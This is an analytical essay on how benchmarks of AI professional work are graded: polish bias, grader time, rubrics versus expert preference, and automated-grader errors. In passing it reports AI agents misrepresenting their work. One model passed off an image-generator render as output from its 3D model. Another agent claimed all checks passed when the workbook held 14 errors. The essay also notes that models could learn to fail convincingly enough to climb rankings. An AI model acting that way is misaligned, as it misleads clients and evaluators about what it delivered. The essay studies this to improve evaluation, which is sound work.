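*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that a rough scientific manuscript used to give reviewers a hint of how much effort had gone into the research. If AI makes every manuscript look professional, reviewers lose that hint and have to work harder to judge the study's quality.

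Graders who notice surface faults first will overrate polished work only if they also stop before finding the deeper faults or forgive the ones they find. On GDPval and the RLI, graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, so if both look better than they are, the two errors may roughly cancel. Graders' preferences would overstate the AI's worth only if the gap between appearance and quality were larger in the AI's work than in the professional's.

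### How long graders look

RLI graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken professionals a mean of 28.9 hours, or 0.7% of the working time. For the median project, which took 11.5 hours, the share is 1.7%. GDPval graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, or 27% of the 404 minutes the tasks took professionals. That share is about 40 times the 0.7% for the RLI.

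RLI graders may have looked long enough despite these ratios, because checking work usually takes less time than producing it, and graders could stop at the first critical flaw.

Because graders stop early, they find hidden flaws only in work that has no obvious ones. This hardly affected the RLI's scores in 2025, when most AI deliverables failed visibly. It matters more for deliverables that look right, and even the full 20 minutes graders had for those is only about 1% of the mean working time. The main protection in 2025 was the research team's recheck of every pass. The Center for AI Safety did not mention a recheck when it published the July 2026 scores.

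### Whether AI work looks better than it is

In 2025, much AI work lacked polish. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables for the Remote Labor Index, including faults a client would notice at once, such as child-like drawings made of basic shapes and robotic voice-overs.

GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first overall and did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's overall lead could reflect a bias toward polish or a correct judgment by graders that clients want presentable files. Claude led on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 did better, but the tasks that call for plain text tend to come from different occupations, which confounds the comparison.

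A bias toward polish can lower an AI's score as well as raise it. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares, 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors, and formatting was the main reason it lost comparisons. If graders gave appearance too much weight, they undervalued GPT-5's work, because its substance was relatively good despite the poor formatting.

Patwardhan and colleagues then tried to fix these faults with a general prompt and changes to the scaffold. The prompt made GPT-5 convert every page or slide to an image and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. The share of agents that inspected their work visually rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, glaring errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by about 5 percentage points.

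Those 5 points may not measure the value of polish alone, because Patwardhan and colleagues say the prompt also encouraged rigorous checks for correctness. However, the lightly edited version they published is mostly about presentation. Its five mandatory steps don't include rechecking calculations. Three deal with how the files look, one with whether they follow the task's instructions, and one with whether the right files are present and open properly.

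Even so, the experiment does not isolate polish. Checking the files against the instructions can reveal missing content, and failure to follow instructions was a common reason for losing. The new scaffold also let the agent download material from the web and chose the best of four attempts, either of which could improve the substance. Removing black squares from a report makes it readable, which helps the client. The 5 points therefore combine better content, better presentation that clients would value, and possibly some bias, in unknown proportions.

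The changes removed a defect that had affected more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, but the win rate rose by only 5 points. The gain would probably have been larger if graders had been judging mostly by appearance. This is weak evidence, because nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had glaring errors and the paper does not report gains separately by file type.

By 2026, it had become easier to find AI work that looked much better than it was. One RLI client wanted a measured floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Such pictures, or renders, normally come from a 3D model of the room. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had made its attractive render with an image generator, while the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen, with no surface textures. A grader had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to discover the substitution,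 because the picture alone suggested competent work.

The fake matters to the client because a picture from an image generator may not match the room's measurements, and nobody can use it to produce a view from another angle. The flaw in Fable 5's engagement ring design was harder to spot. The design was much better than earlier AI attempts, but up close, the prongs holding the stone had simple, rounded shapes that a professional would not have delivered.

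Agents may leave hidden faults because they mostly repair the errors they can see. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes an agent that built a financial model of the retailer TJX. The agent fixed two programming errors it ran into and reported that all its final checks had passed. The workbook still contained 14 spreadsheet errors, which left rows of the income statement, balance sheet and cash-flow statement unusable for automatic checking, and it failed 13 of 22 essential checks. A person who opened the workbook might have spotted some of these errors quickly, so the case helps explain how agents miss faults but is weaker evidence that graders would miss them.

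These examples make it plausible that AI work has a larger gap between appearance and substance than professional work, but they do not show how often this is true. To find out, researchers would need to score the appearance and the substance of AI and professional deliverables for the same tasks.

### What investment bankers preferred

BankerToolBench comes closest to separating polish from substance. Handshake AI built it with help from 502 current and former investment bankers. Its 100 tasks take bankers five hours on average and up to 21. An automated grader scores each deliverable on an average of 150 rubric criteria, with the most weight on technical correctness.

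Claude Opus 4.6 met 63% of the criteria for presentation and client readiness, the most of any model. GPT-5.4 led on technical correctness, with 57%. Lau and colleagues write that Opus 4.6's work looked promising, but that most of the key values in its spreadsheets were typed in instead of calculated by formulas, which is unacceptable in investment banking. Comparing the two models is therefore a good test of whether experts reward polish over substance.

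Bankers compared pairs of AI deliverables for the same task without knowing which models had made them. They picked the one with better formatting, the one with better accuracy and the one that was better overall. Lau and colleagues then calculated how often the bankers preferred the model with the higher rubric score, leaving out ties:

| Question | GPT-5.4 against Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | GPT-5.4 against Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) |
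|---|---|---|
| Better formatting | 100.0% | 51.7% |
| Better accuracy | 97.7% | 82.6% |
| Better overall | 97.8% | 75.9% |

The comparison with Grok 4 is little help in judging the effect of polish, because one model was better at nearly everything. In the comparison with Opus 4.6, the bankers' views on formatting had no relation to the rubric score, while their views on accuracy usually matched it. The bottom figure would be about 52% if they had chosen the better deliverable by formatting alone, and about 83% if they had chosen by accuracy alone. The actual figure, 75.9%, is much closer to the second, as if the bankers had followed their judgement of accuracy in nearly four cases out of five.

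This is weak evidence against a strong bias toward polish. The percentages for Opus 4.6 are based on 15 of 29, 19 of 23 and 22 of 29 verdicts. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 34% to 69% for formatting and from 63% to 93% for accuracy. Lau and colleagues also do not report how often each banker's overall choice matched their choice on formatting, which would be a more direct test.

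The same counts suggest that differences in formatting were easier to see than differences in accuracy. If the bankers answered every question in all 30 comparisons, they called seven ties on accuracy and one on formatting.

The bankers' judgements of accuracy also had a weakness. When Lau and colleagues later asked the bankers about criteria they might have forgotten, many admitted missing critical checks, such as whether formulas produced the key values in a spreadsheet. Lau and colleagues do not say how many, and asking about forgotten criteria encourages such admissions. But using formulas for these values is a basic requirement of the bankers' profession, and one of the models they were comparing systematically failed to do so.

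The oversight probably changed few results in the comparison with Opus 4.6. Only seven of the 29 overall verdicts went against the model with the higher rubric score. If noticing the typed-in numbers would only have moved bankers toward that model, at most seven verdicts would have changed. The oversight could matter more when the other deliverable comes from a person, because an experienced banker would normally build a spreadsheet with working formulas, and a grader who doesn't check for them gives the banker no credit for that work. GDPval compares AI deliverables with professional ones, so it is more exposed to this mistake, although its graders' long inspections make them more likely to avoid it.

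Bankers were more critical when asked about using the work. In a separate exercise, 21 bankers gave 172 ratings of how close deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were to something they would send to their boss. They rated none as ready to send, so whatever effect polish had on them, it did not persuade them that the work was finished.

### Why votes and reviews cannot settle the question

A much larger set of preferences comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. They estimated how features of an answer's presentation related to winning, controlling for which models wrote the answers.

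Bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently linked to winning. Controlling for length and other features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, a fairly typical difference, had 11% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, that means a 52.6% chance of winning instead of 50%. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds.

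The effect on rankings was larger because some models consistently use heavy formatting. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. If formatting had simply misled voters, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with Epoch AI's index of model capabilities and found a correlation of 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all the measured features. The drop to 0.70 is small enough to be chance, but neither adjustment improved the correlation.

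Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that two explanations fit. Voters may like formatting for its own sake, or better models may organise their answers more clearly, in which case adjusting for formatting removes real quality. Only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed can separate the two. Research on length in legal work, such as *JudgmentBench* (2026), has the same problem.

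AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes a similar problem in scientific publishing, drawing on research led by Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley. In papers that people write themselves, poor writing tends to go with poor research. With AI-written text the relationship reverses, and polished, complex writing often accompanies work that journals do not publish. This supports the claim that polish is no longer a sign of substance, but it does not show that polish fools reviewers, because these papers did not get past them.

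### Experiments that hold the content fixed

*AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, from the software company Atlassian, reports the most relevant experiment. In it, 903 office workers each reviewed one version of a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It planned a self-help website without any way of getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the fall in requests. Some reviewers saw rough notes, some saw an AI-polished version, and some saw the polished version labeled "Early Draft" with a request for feedback.

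Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely than reviewers of the rough version to point out the missing plan, and 15% less likely to point out the wrong measure of success. These reductions are relative, so if 50% of the rough version's reviewers had spotted the missing plan, for example, 39% of the polished version's reviewers would have. The polished version's reviewers spent 62% more time on the review, so haste does not explain why they missed the flaws. They were also 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finalised.

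This is good evidence that polish can hide faults as well as please reviewers, but it has limits as evidence about benchmarks. Atlassian does not report the underlying detection rates or margins of error. The AI changed the wording as well as the layout, so harder language may explain part of the effect. Reviewers also saw only one draft, while GDPval and RLI graders see the AI's deliverable beside a professional's, which could help them notice what is missing.

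Experience seemed to protect people from being misled by polish, which made no meaningful difference to how often managers, or workers aged 46 and over, found the flaws. GDPval's graders are experts in the relevant occupation and may be similarly resistant. However, the BankerToolBench bankers were also professionals, and many still missed the formulas.

The label also nearly eliminated the effect. This suggests that a warning makes people look more carefully, and the RLI graders' training in typical AI faults may act as such a warning. GDPval's blinding protects the AI from prejudice but may also make graders more easily swayed by polish, a trade-off nobody has tested.

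In a smaller experiment, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured preference directly, using pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bold text. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. With only 60 judgements, the true figure could be between about 44% and 69%, so they may have had no preference. Four of the five automated graders preferred the formatted answer in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Results from automated graders are a poor guide to the size of any biases in human graders.

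Researchers can also run the reverse test, keeping the appearance fixed and damaging the content. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) did this with seven copies of a finished data science project, planting one error in each. In one copy, the headline stated the wrong main finding, and in another, a program that was supposed to test the data read it without checking anything. Seven automated graders marked every copy three times. The original scored 95%, and the only error that lowered the mark substantially was passing off random numbers as US Geological Survey data. The graders evidently missed several serious faults or gave them little weight. A version with human experts would show how much GDPval and RLI graders miss.

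None of these experiments had experts compare finished professional deliverables that differed only in appearance. Such a test would be feasible. Researchers could take AI deliverables from GDPval, make a plain and a polished version of each with the same text, numbers and formulas, and have blinded experts compare one version or the other with the professional's work. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take roughly 390 independent comparisons per version. At 109 minutes each, the 780 comparisons would take about 1,400 hours, or about 40% of the time GDPval's 1,980 comparisons for a single model would take at the same pace.

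That would measure G, the effect of polish on graders. C is harder to measure because someone would have to use both versions, for instance by changing the spreadsheet's assumptions or building the bathroom from the plans.

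## Whether rubrics and automated graders do better than expert preference

Neither rubrics nor automated graders have clearly done better than expert preference, though either might catch faults that graders overlook in polished work. In the most direct comparison so far, lawyers using rubrics were worse at telling stronger work from weaker than lawyers who chose between two documents, although much of the difference may come from length. Automated graders often rank models correctly, but they can overstate the share of a model's work that is good enough by a factor of two or three.

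### The case for and against rubrics

A rubric makes the grader check things that are easy to forget. A line about formulas, for example, would have helped the BankerToolBench bankers who forgot to check for them. A rubric also records the reasons for a score, which a bare preference does not. If a memo loses 4 points out of 20, its author can see which criteria it failed, dispute a decision, or argue that a criterion was worth too many points.

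Experts can apply written criteria fairly consistently. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, pairs of experts decided whether answers met each criterion, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.59. That is higher than the 0.42 or so for GDPval's graders, but the question was also easier, because two lawyers will more readily agree on whether a memo mentions a deadline than on which of two memos is better.

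The main objection to rubrics is that quality may not be reducible to a list of items. Mazeika and colleagues tried a separate rubric for each RLI project but dropped the idea because a deliverable could satisfy every listed item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. For example, a logo can have the right name, colours and file format and still look amateurish. Adding "looks professional" to the rubric would bring back the overall judgement the rubric was supposed to replace.

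Rubrics also miss faults that nobody anticipated. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business school cases and graded the answers against instructors' solutions. They acknowledge that this grading checks only the listed criteria and ignores false or unsupported statements elsewhere in the answer. Rubric scores also depend heavily on how points are combined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. A missed criterion may be trivial or may make the answer unusable, so neither figure measures the share of answers a manager could use.

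A rubric that grades method can be a poor guide to results. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 16 tasks in analysing microscope images, all taken from published studies with known results. One score compared the agent's output with the published result, and another used a rubric to rate how the agent carried out and reported the analysis. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.29 across all runs, and 0.09 without the runs that had almost completely failed. When a cell biologist filled in the rubric for 20 runs, the correlation was −0.03, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Good marks for method are therefore little evidence of a correct answer, but this doesn't make the rubric a bad one, because it deliberately ignored the final result.

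### Lawyers using both methods

For *JudgmentBench*, published in May 2026 and later revised, researchers from Stanford, Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey had 51 lawyers use both methods on the same 30 legal tasks. The tasks included rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting counterarguments to a brief.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers needed a ranking of outputs that depended on neither method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs for each task at three intended levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompts differed only in the level specified for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers considered a method better if it recovered the intended order more often.

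The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between scoring three outputs against an expert-written rubric on one task and comparing three outputs in pairs on the next. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
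| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the order was right on every task, and 0 means that it was no better than random. Most of the difference between 0.908 and 0.150 comes from pooling. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 preferences. If each preference is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority would be right about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore turns a 13-point advantage into the difference between an almost perfect order and a poor one. A benchmark with three lawyers per comparison would benefit much less from pooling than one with 17.

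The rubrics did badly mainly because most criteria did not distinguish between the outputs. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the five rubrics they examined, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness, so an output with better judgement or more nuance would have gained little. Other rubrics might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

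Individual lawyers chose the same level as the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time. They usually saw different outputs written to the same level, so this measures agreement about levels rather than about identical documents. The figure adds little to the 66.9%, because the majority nearly always favoured the higher level. Pairs of lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time, about what we would expect if every lawyer had independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%).

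The intended order may be an imperfect standard. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience preferred the higher-level output in only 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have read less carefully, or they may have seen little improvement in the outputs that the researchers called excellent. If the second explanation is right, a method that recovers the intended order less often is not necessarily worse.

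### How much of the preference was for length

The higher-level outputs were also longer. On a typical task, the excellent output had about twice as many words as the intermediate one. A grader who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker, intermediate output that was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate output would have about 3,000. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now more often preferred the output that was meant to be worse.

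To estimate the role of length, the researchers split the advantage of the excellent output into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and it has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

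The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. The second assumption is doubtful, because careful legal work is often longer to cover exceptions and competing readings. A 3,000-word memo may contain useful analysis that the 1,000-word version lacked, in which case some of the 66% is a preference for substance. If Claude instead reached the target by padding, the new version was worse than the old one, and the lawyers' preference for length was even stronger than the estimate suggests.

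In the original comparisons, lawyers picked the higher-level output 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% of the time when it was largest, so they did not simply reward every extra word. They may still have responded to which document was longer, regardless of the size of the difference.

Under the model, the excellent output would win 57.0% of the time if both outputs were equally long, not far above the 54.2% that lawyers achieved with rubrics. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 57.0% comes from a subset of pairs. Rubrics may also favour longer answers, which the follow-up did not test. Still, preference might have only a small advantage over rubrics once length is equal.

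### How well automated graders agree with experts

GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The 5-point gap is about a quarter of the agreement that experts achieve beyond chance. If all disagreement came from random errors, the automated grader would pick the wrong deliverable about 26% of the time and experts about 18%.

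The automated grader did worse on deliverables from strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models tend to favour their own answers, and they do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

A rubric does not remove this self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a test. They counted how often each automated grader wrongly passed a failed criterion in its own work and in the work of unrelated models. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own work as with theirs. It was also the most accurate grader, right on 97% of criteria, so its mistakes were rare but concentrated in its own code. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria that require more judgement,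 self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Not every grader had the bias, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick graded its own medical answers more harshly than other models' answers.

Pombal and colleagues found that graders showed much stronger self-preference when they chose between two answers than when they used a rubric. A majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced the bias without eliminating it. Hiding the models' names is unlikely to help much. In another medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), telling graders which model had written each answer slightly reduced their self-preference.

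Automated graders may also fail to recognise mistakes they would make themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write questions with reference answers, and tested how well models could tell correct responses from incorrect ones. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.86 when it had a human reference answer and 0.16 when it used its own. The models are now old, but the problem could persist wherever graders and candidates find the same things difficult.

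With well-defined criteria, automated graders can do as well as people. In *PRBench*, two of the three graders tested agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But a result for human work may not carry over to AI work. *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German law problems, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer. The model passed on human-written answers but failed on AI-written ones, although the study had only five reviewers.

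A grader can match the intended order of outputs without agreeing with experts. In *JudgmentBench*, all eight automated graders did better with preferences than with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the output intended to rank higher 89.0% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. That does not show better legal judgement, because always choosing the longer output would have scored 99.3%.

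### Why a correct ranking can come with the wrong level

Patel and colleagues had three automated graders, one each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, score answers by one model from each company. All three graders put the models in the same order overall, but they gave identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions. Errors on single questions largely cancel when models are ranked across all 615. The accuracy of the scores is less clear. Automated and human scores had a moderate correlation of 0.54 on ten assignments that three people had also graded, but that is a very small sample.

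The RLI provides a clearer example. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The team tuned its threshold on four older models until it passed about 3% of their deliverables, close to the 3.3% that people had passed. It then graded two newer models with the same threshold:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated grader |
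|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated grader still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its order and the human one. A formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) helps explain how both results are possible:

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here s is the share of acceptable deliverables that the grader passes, and f is the share of unacceptable ones that it passes. If s is 80% and f is 10%, an agent with a true success rate of 5% would score 13.5%, and one with a true rate of 10% would score 17%. The better agent still comes first, but both scores are too high. The ranking will be right as long as s is larger than f and both are the same for every agent, but an agent's score will match its true success rate only if the grader wrongly passes as many deliverables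 as it wrongly fails.

On the RLI, the grader's rate of false passes, f, more than tripled between the older models and GPT-5.5. For the older models, f was at most 3.4%, even if every pass was a mistake. With GPT-5.5, the grader passed about 43 of the 240 projects, while people passed 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, the grader wrongly passed 28 of the other 225, so f was at least 12.4%.

The likely reason is that GPT-5.5's failures, such as the faked bathroom render, were more convincing than those of older models. The Center for AI Safety says automated graders are bad at catching such fakes because, like the agents they grade, they struggle to operate professional software. Graders had this problem even when they could compare the work with the professional's deliverable. The models' ranking stayed the same because those that succeeded more often also failed more convincingly. A model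 that learned to fail more convincingly without succeeding more often would rise in the ranking without deserving to.

Researchers can correct the reported rate if they know s and f:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the grader's error rates from a sample that people have also graded. The sample has to include work from the model being evaluated, because using one calibration for all models gives systematically wrong comparisons when the grader's error rates differ between them (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

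BIABench's automated grader made lopsided errors that almost disappear in the average. A cell biologist checked its decisions on 922 rubric items. The two agreed on 87% of them, and the automated grader's overall pass rate was only two points too high. But it passed 27% of the items that the biologist had failed and failed only 7% of those the biologist had passed. The errors nearly cancelled because the biologist had passed about three-quarters of the items. With the same error rates, the formula gives very different results for weaker or stronger work:

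| Items that deserve to pass | Items the automated grader would pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 74% | 76% |
| 95% | 90% |

A grader that would more than triple a weak agent's score can therefore look well calibrated in a validation study if most of the work in the study is good. The size of the error also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four automated graders approved answers 14 to 32 percentage points more often than a strict clinician did, but the evidence that they were too lenient was weaker when the comparison was with a more lenient clinician.

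### Choosing a method for ranking, level or diagnosis

For **ranking** models, expert preference has the best evidence behind it, if many experts vote and the researchers check whether output length explains the result. An automated grader is a reasonable cheap substitute when the models differ a lot and none is related to the grader. It is less useful when the models perform similarly. People passed five more projects by Opus 4.8 than by GPT-5.5, while the RLI's automated grader passed only about two more.

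To measure the **absolute level** of performance, people still have to judge the work against a fixed standard, such as a professional's deliverable. A preference between two AI deliverables doesn't show whether either is good enough, and a rubric average shows this only if someone has established which criteria a usable deliverable must meet. Automated graders can reduce the amount of judging by sorting deliverables first. For GPT-5.5, people could have inspected the 43 projects that the automated grader passed and would have rejected at least 28. They would also have needed to inspect a random sample of the other 197, because the grader may have failed some good work.

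For **diagnosis**, rubrics are the best choice. JudgmentBench provides an example. When GPT-5.4 graded with rubrics, it gave the excellent outputs lower total scores than the intermediate ones on most tasks. The researchers could see from the itemised scores, as they could not have from preferences alone, that better outputs earned more points but also lost more to penalties. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

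Using a grader for diagnosis requires evidence that it is accurate on each criterion. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an automated grader's scores for patent drafts correlated at 0.72 overall with a patent attorney's, but at only 0.10 on the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. More detailed grading can also be less accurate. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that models graded more accurately with a single rubric than when the researchers split the task into separate criteria.

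Experts could also use a rubric as a checklist before giving an overall preference. That would remind them of easily forgotten checks while leaving them free to weigh faults the rubric doesn't list. JudgmentBench suggests this combination but does not test it.

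## Being preferred, being good enough and being accepted by a client

A deliverable can beat its rival and still be useless to a client, and one that loses can be good enough to use. Benchmarks of paid work collect several different verdicts, and people who quote the scores often run them together:

| Verdict | What someone decides | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a rival | Which of two deliverables is better | The RLI's comparisons between two AIs |
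| As good as a professional's | Whether the AI's deliverable at least equals the human one | GDPval's score with ties counted |
| Hypothetical acceptance | Whether an imagined client would take the deliverable | The "reasonable client" in the RLI's grading scale |
| Actual acceptance | Whether to take a deliverable one has really commissioned | Neither benchmark |

AI work can win a comparison and still be unusable. Claude Fable 5's engagement ring for the RLI easily beat earlier AI attempts, but the Center for AI Safety wrote that no client would accept any of the three Fable 5 deliverables it had published, including the ring, as finished work.

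It is just as common for an AI's work to lose the comparison and still be good enough. Suppose a client needs a two-page summary of a market by noon. The AI's summary covers everything the client asked for, and the professional's also compares the two main competitors. Most graders would prefer the professional's, but the client could use either.

Matching a professional's work does not guarantee that a client will accept the result, because the professional's work may be poor too. Counting ties as successes also changes the comparison between models. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 on a very high reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by 10 percentage points if only wins count and by 3 if ties count too.

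### A second look at GPT-5's losses

The second ratings of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, some of which reversed the original verdict, are also evidence of how many losing deliverables were usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the experts four categories:

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% |
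| Bad | Not fit for use, but not dangerous | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the professional's was stronger | about 48% |
| Model better | The expert disagreed with the original grader | about 23% |

The paper gives the 3%, the 23% and a total of 29% for the two worst categories, and the other two figures follow by subtraction. About 71% of the losing deliverables were therefore usable in the second expert's opinion. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons. If every win was usable and every other comparison was a loss, the usable share of all its deliverables was

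39% + 61% × 71% ≈ 82%

A model that beat the professional in two comparisons out of five may thus have produced something usable in four out of five.

The weakest assumption is that every win was usable. The experts could reclassify a loss as usable, but nobody rechecked the wins, so the review could only raise the estimate. If 29% of the wins were also unfit for use, the usable share would be 71%. This is a reasonable lower figure because wins should be better than losses on average.

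Ties have the opposite effect on the estimate. The 39.0% excludes them, so some of the remaining 61% were ties rather than losses. If 10% of the comparisons were ties and all the tied deliverables were usable, the estimate would rise to about 85%.

The ratings themselves are uncertain, since experts often disagree. The answer options mention "the model completion", so the experts probably knew which deliverable was the AI's, which could have made them harsher or more forgiving. An "acceptable" rating shows only hypothetical acceptance, since it is one expert's guess about whether the work would be used. A usable share of 70% to 85% seems a fair estimate for GPT-5 on these tasks, but it should not be applied to other models. A model whose wins come from good formatting could have a higher win rate than GPT-5 and a lower usable share.

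### Two questions on one scale

To pass on the RLI's grading scale, a deliverable has to match the professional's and also be acceptable to a reasonable client. A fail is described as work that does neither. Neither grade fits the AI's market summary in the example above, which is acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Graders who focus on the comparison with the professional's work will fail it, while those who focus on whether a client would accept it may pass it.

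Descriptions of the score differ in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues define the automation rate as the share of projects that the AI completes at least as well as the professional. Scale Labs defines success as work that a reasonable client would accept, and the Center for AI Safety describes quality that "a paying client would actually accept", but no paying client judged any of the AI deliverables.

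The professional's deliverable can also be better than the client needed. In some projects the freelancer added features that the brief does not mention, and graders get a note telling them to ignore these. But a freelancer who did the requested work more thoroughly than necessary still raises the standard that the AI has to meet.

This could matter a lot for anyone who reads the automation rate as an acceptance rate. If one in ten of the failed deliverables was weaker than the professional's but acceptable, clients would have accepted about 12% of the best agent's work in 2025, not 2.5%. For Fable 5 the figure would be about 24% instead of 15.8%. The published list of faults isn't enough to tell how common such cases were. Between 36% and 53% of the 2025 deliverables were incomplete or had corrupt files, depending on how far the two groups overlap, and a client would refuse most of those.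 Most of the others had poor quality or inconsistencies, some of which a client might tolerate.

However, the ambiguity does not explain why GDPval scores are so much higher, because GDPval gives no credit for weaker but acceptable work either. If some RLI graders pass such work, the RLI is more lenient than GDPval in this respect, and the ambiguous wording narrows the gap between the scores.

The wording could widen the gap between GDPval and RLI scores only if some deliverables match the professional's and still fail the client test. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval, excluding ties, and 1.7% on the RLI. Suppose GDPval also required deliverables to be acceptable, and 29% of GPT-5's wins failed that requirement, the same share as among its losses. Its score would fall to about 28%, closing 11 of the 37 points between the two results. Closing the whole gap would require about 96% of the wins to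 be unacceptable. Even 11 points is probably too many, because a deliverable that an expert prefers to a professional's should seldom be unfit for use. The difference in the kinds of work remains the better explanation for the gap.

The RLI team could easily fix the scale by asking graders separately whether the AI's or the professional's deliverable is closer to acceptable and which is better overall. Graders already answer both questions when they compare two AI deliverables. The answers would show how many of the failed deliverables a client could have used.

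### How much time usable work saves

The estimate of how much time AI saves also depends on whether one counts preferred work or usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time for a task done with AI as M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the time for the AI's attempt, R is the time for the expert's check, and (1 − w) × H is the expected time for redoing the task. With GPT-5's win rate as w, the expert is only 1.12 times as fast as without the AI.

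But an expert with a deadline will not redo a report merely because their own version would have been a little better. If they redo only unusable work, w should be the usable share:

4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.82) × 404 ≈ 186 minutes

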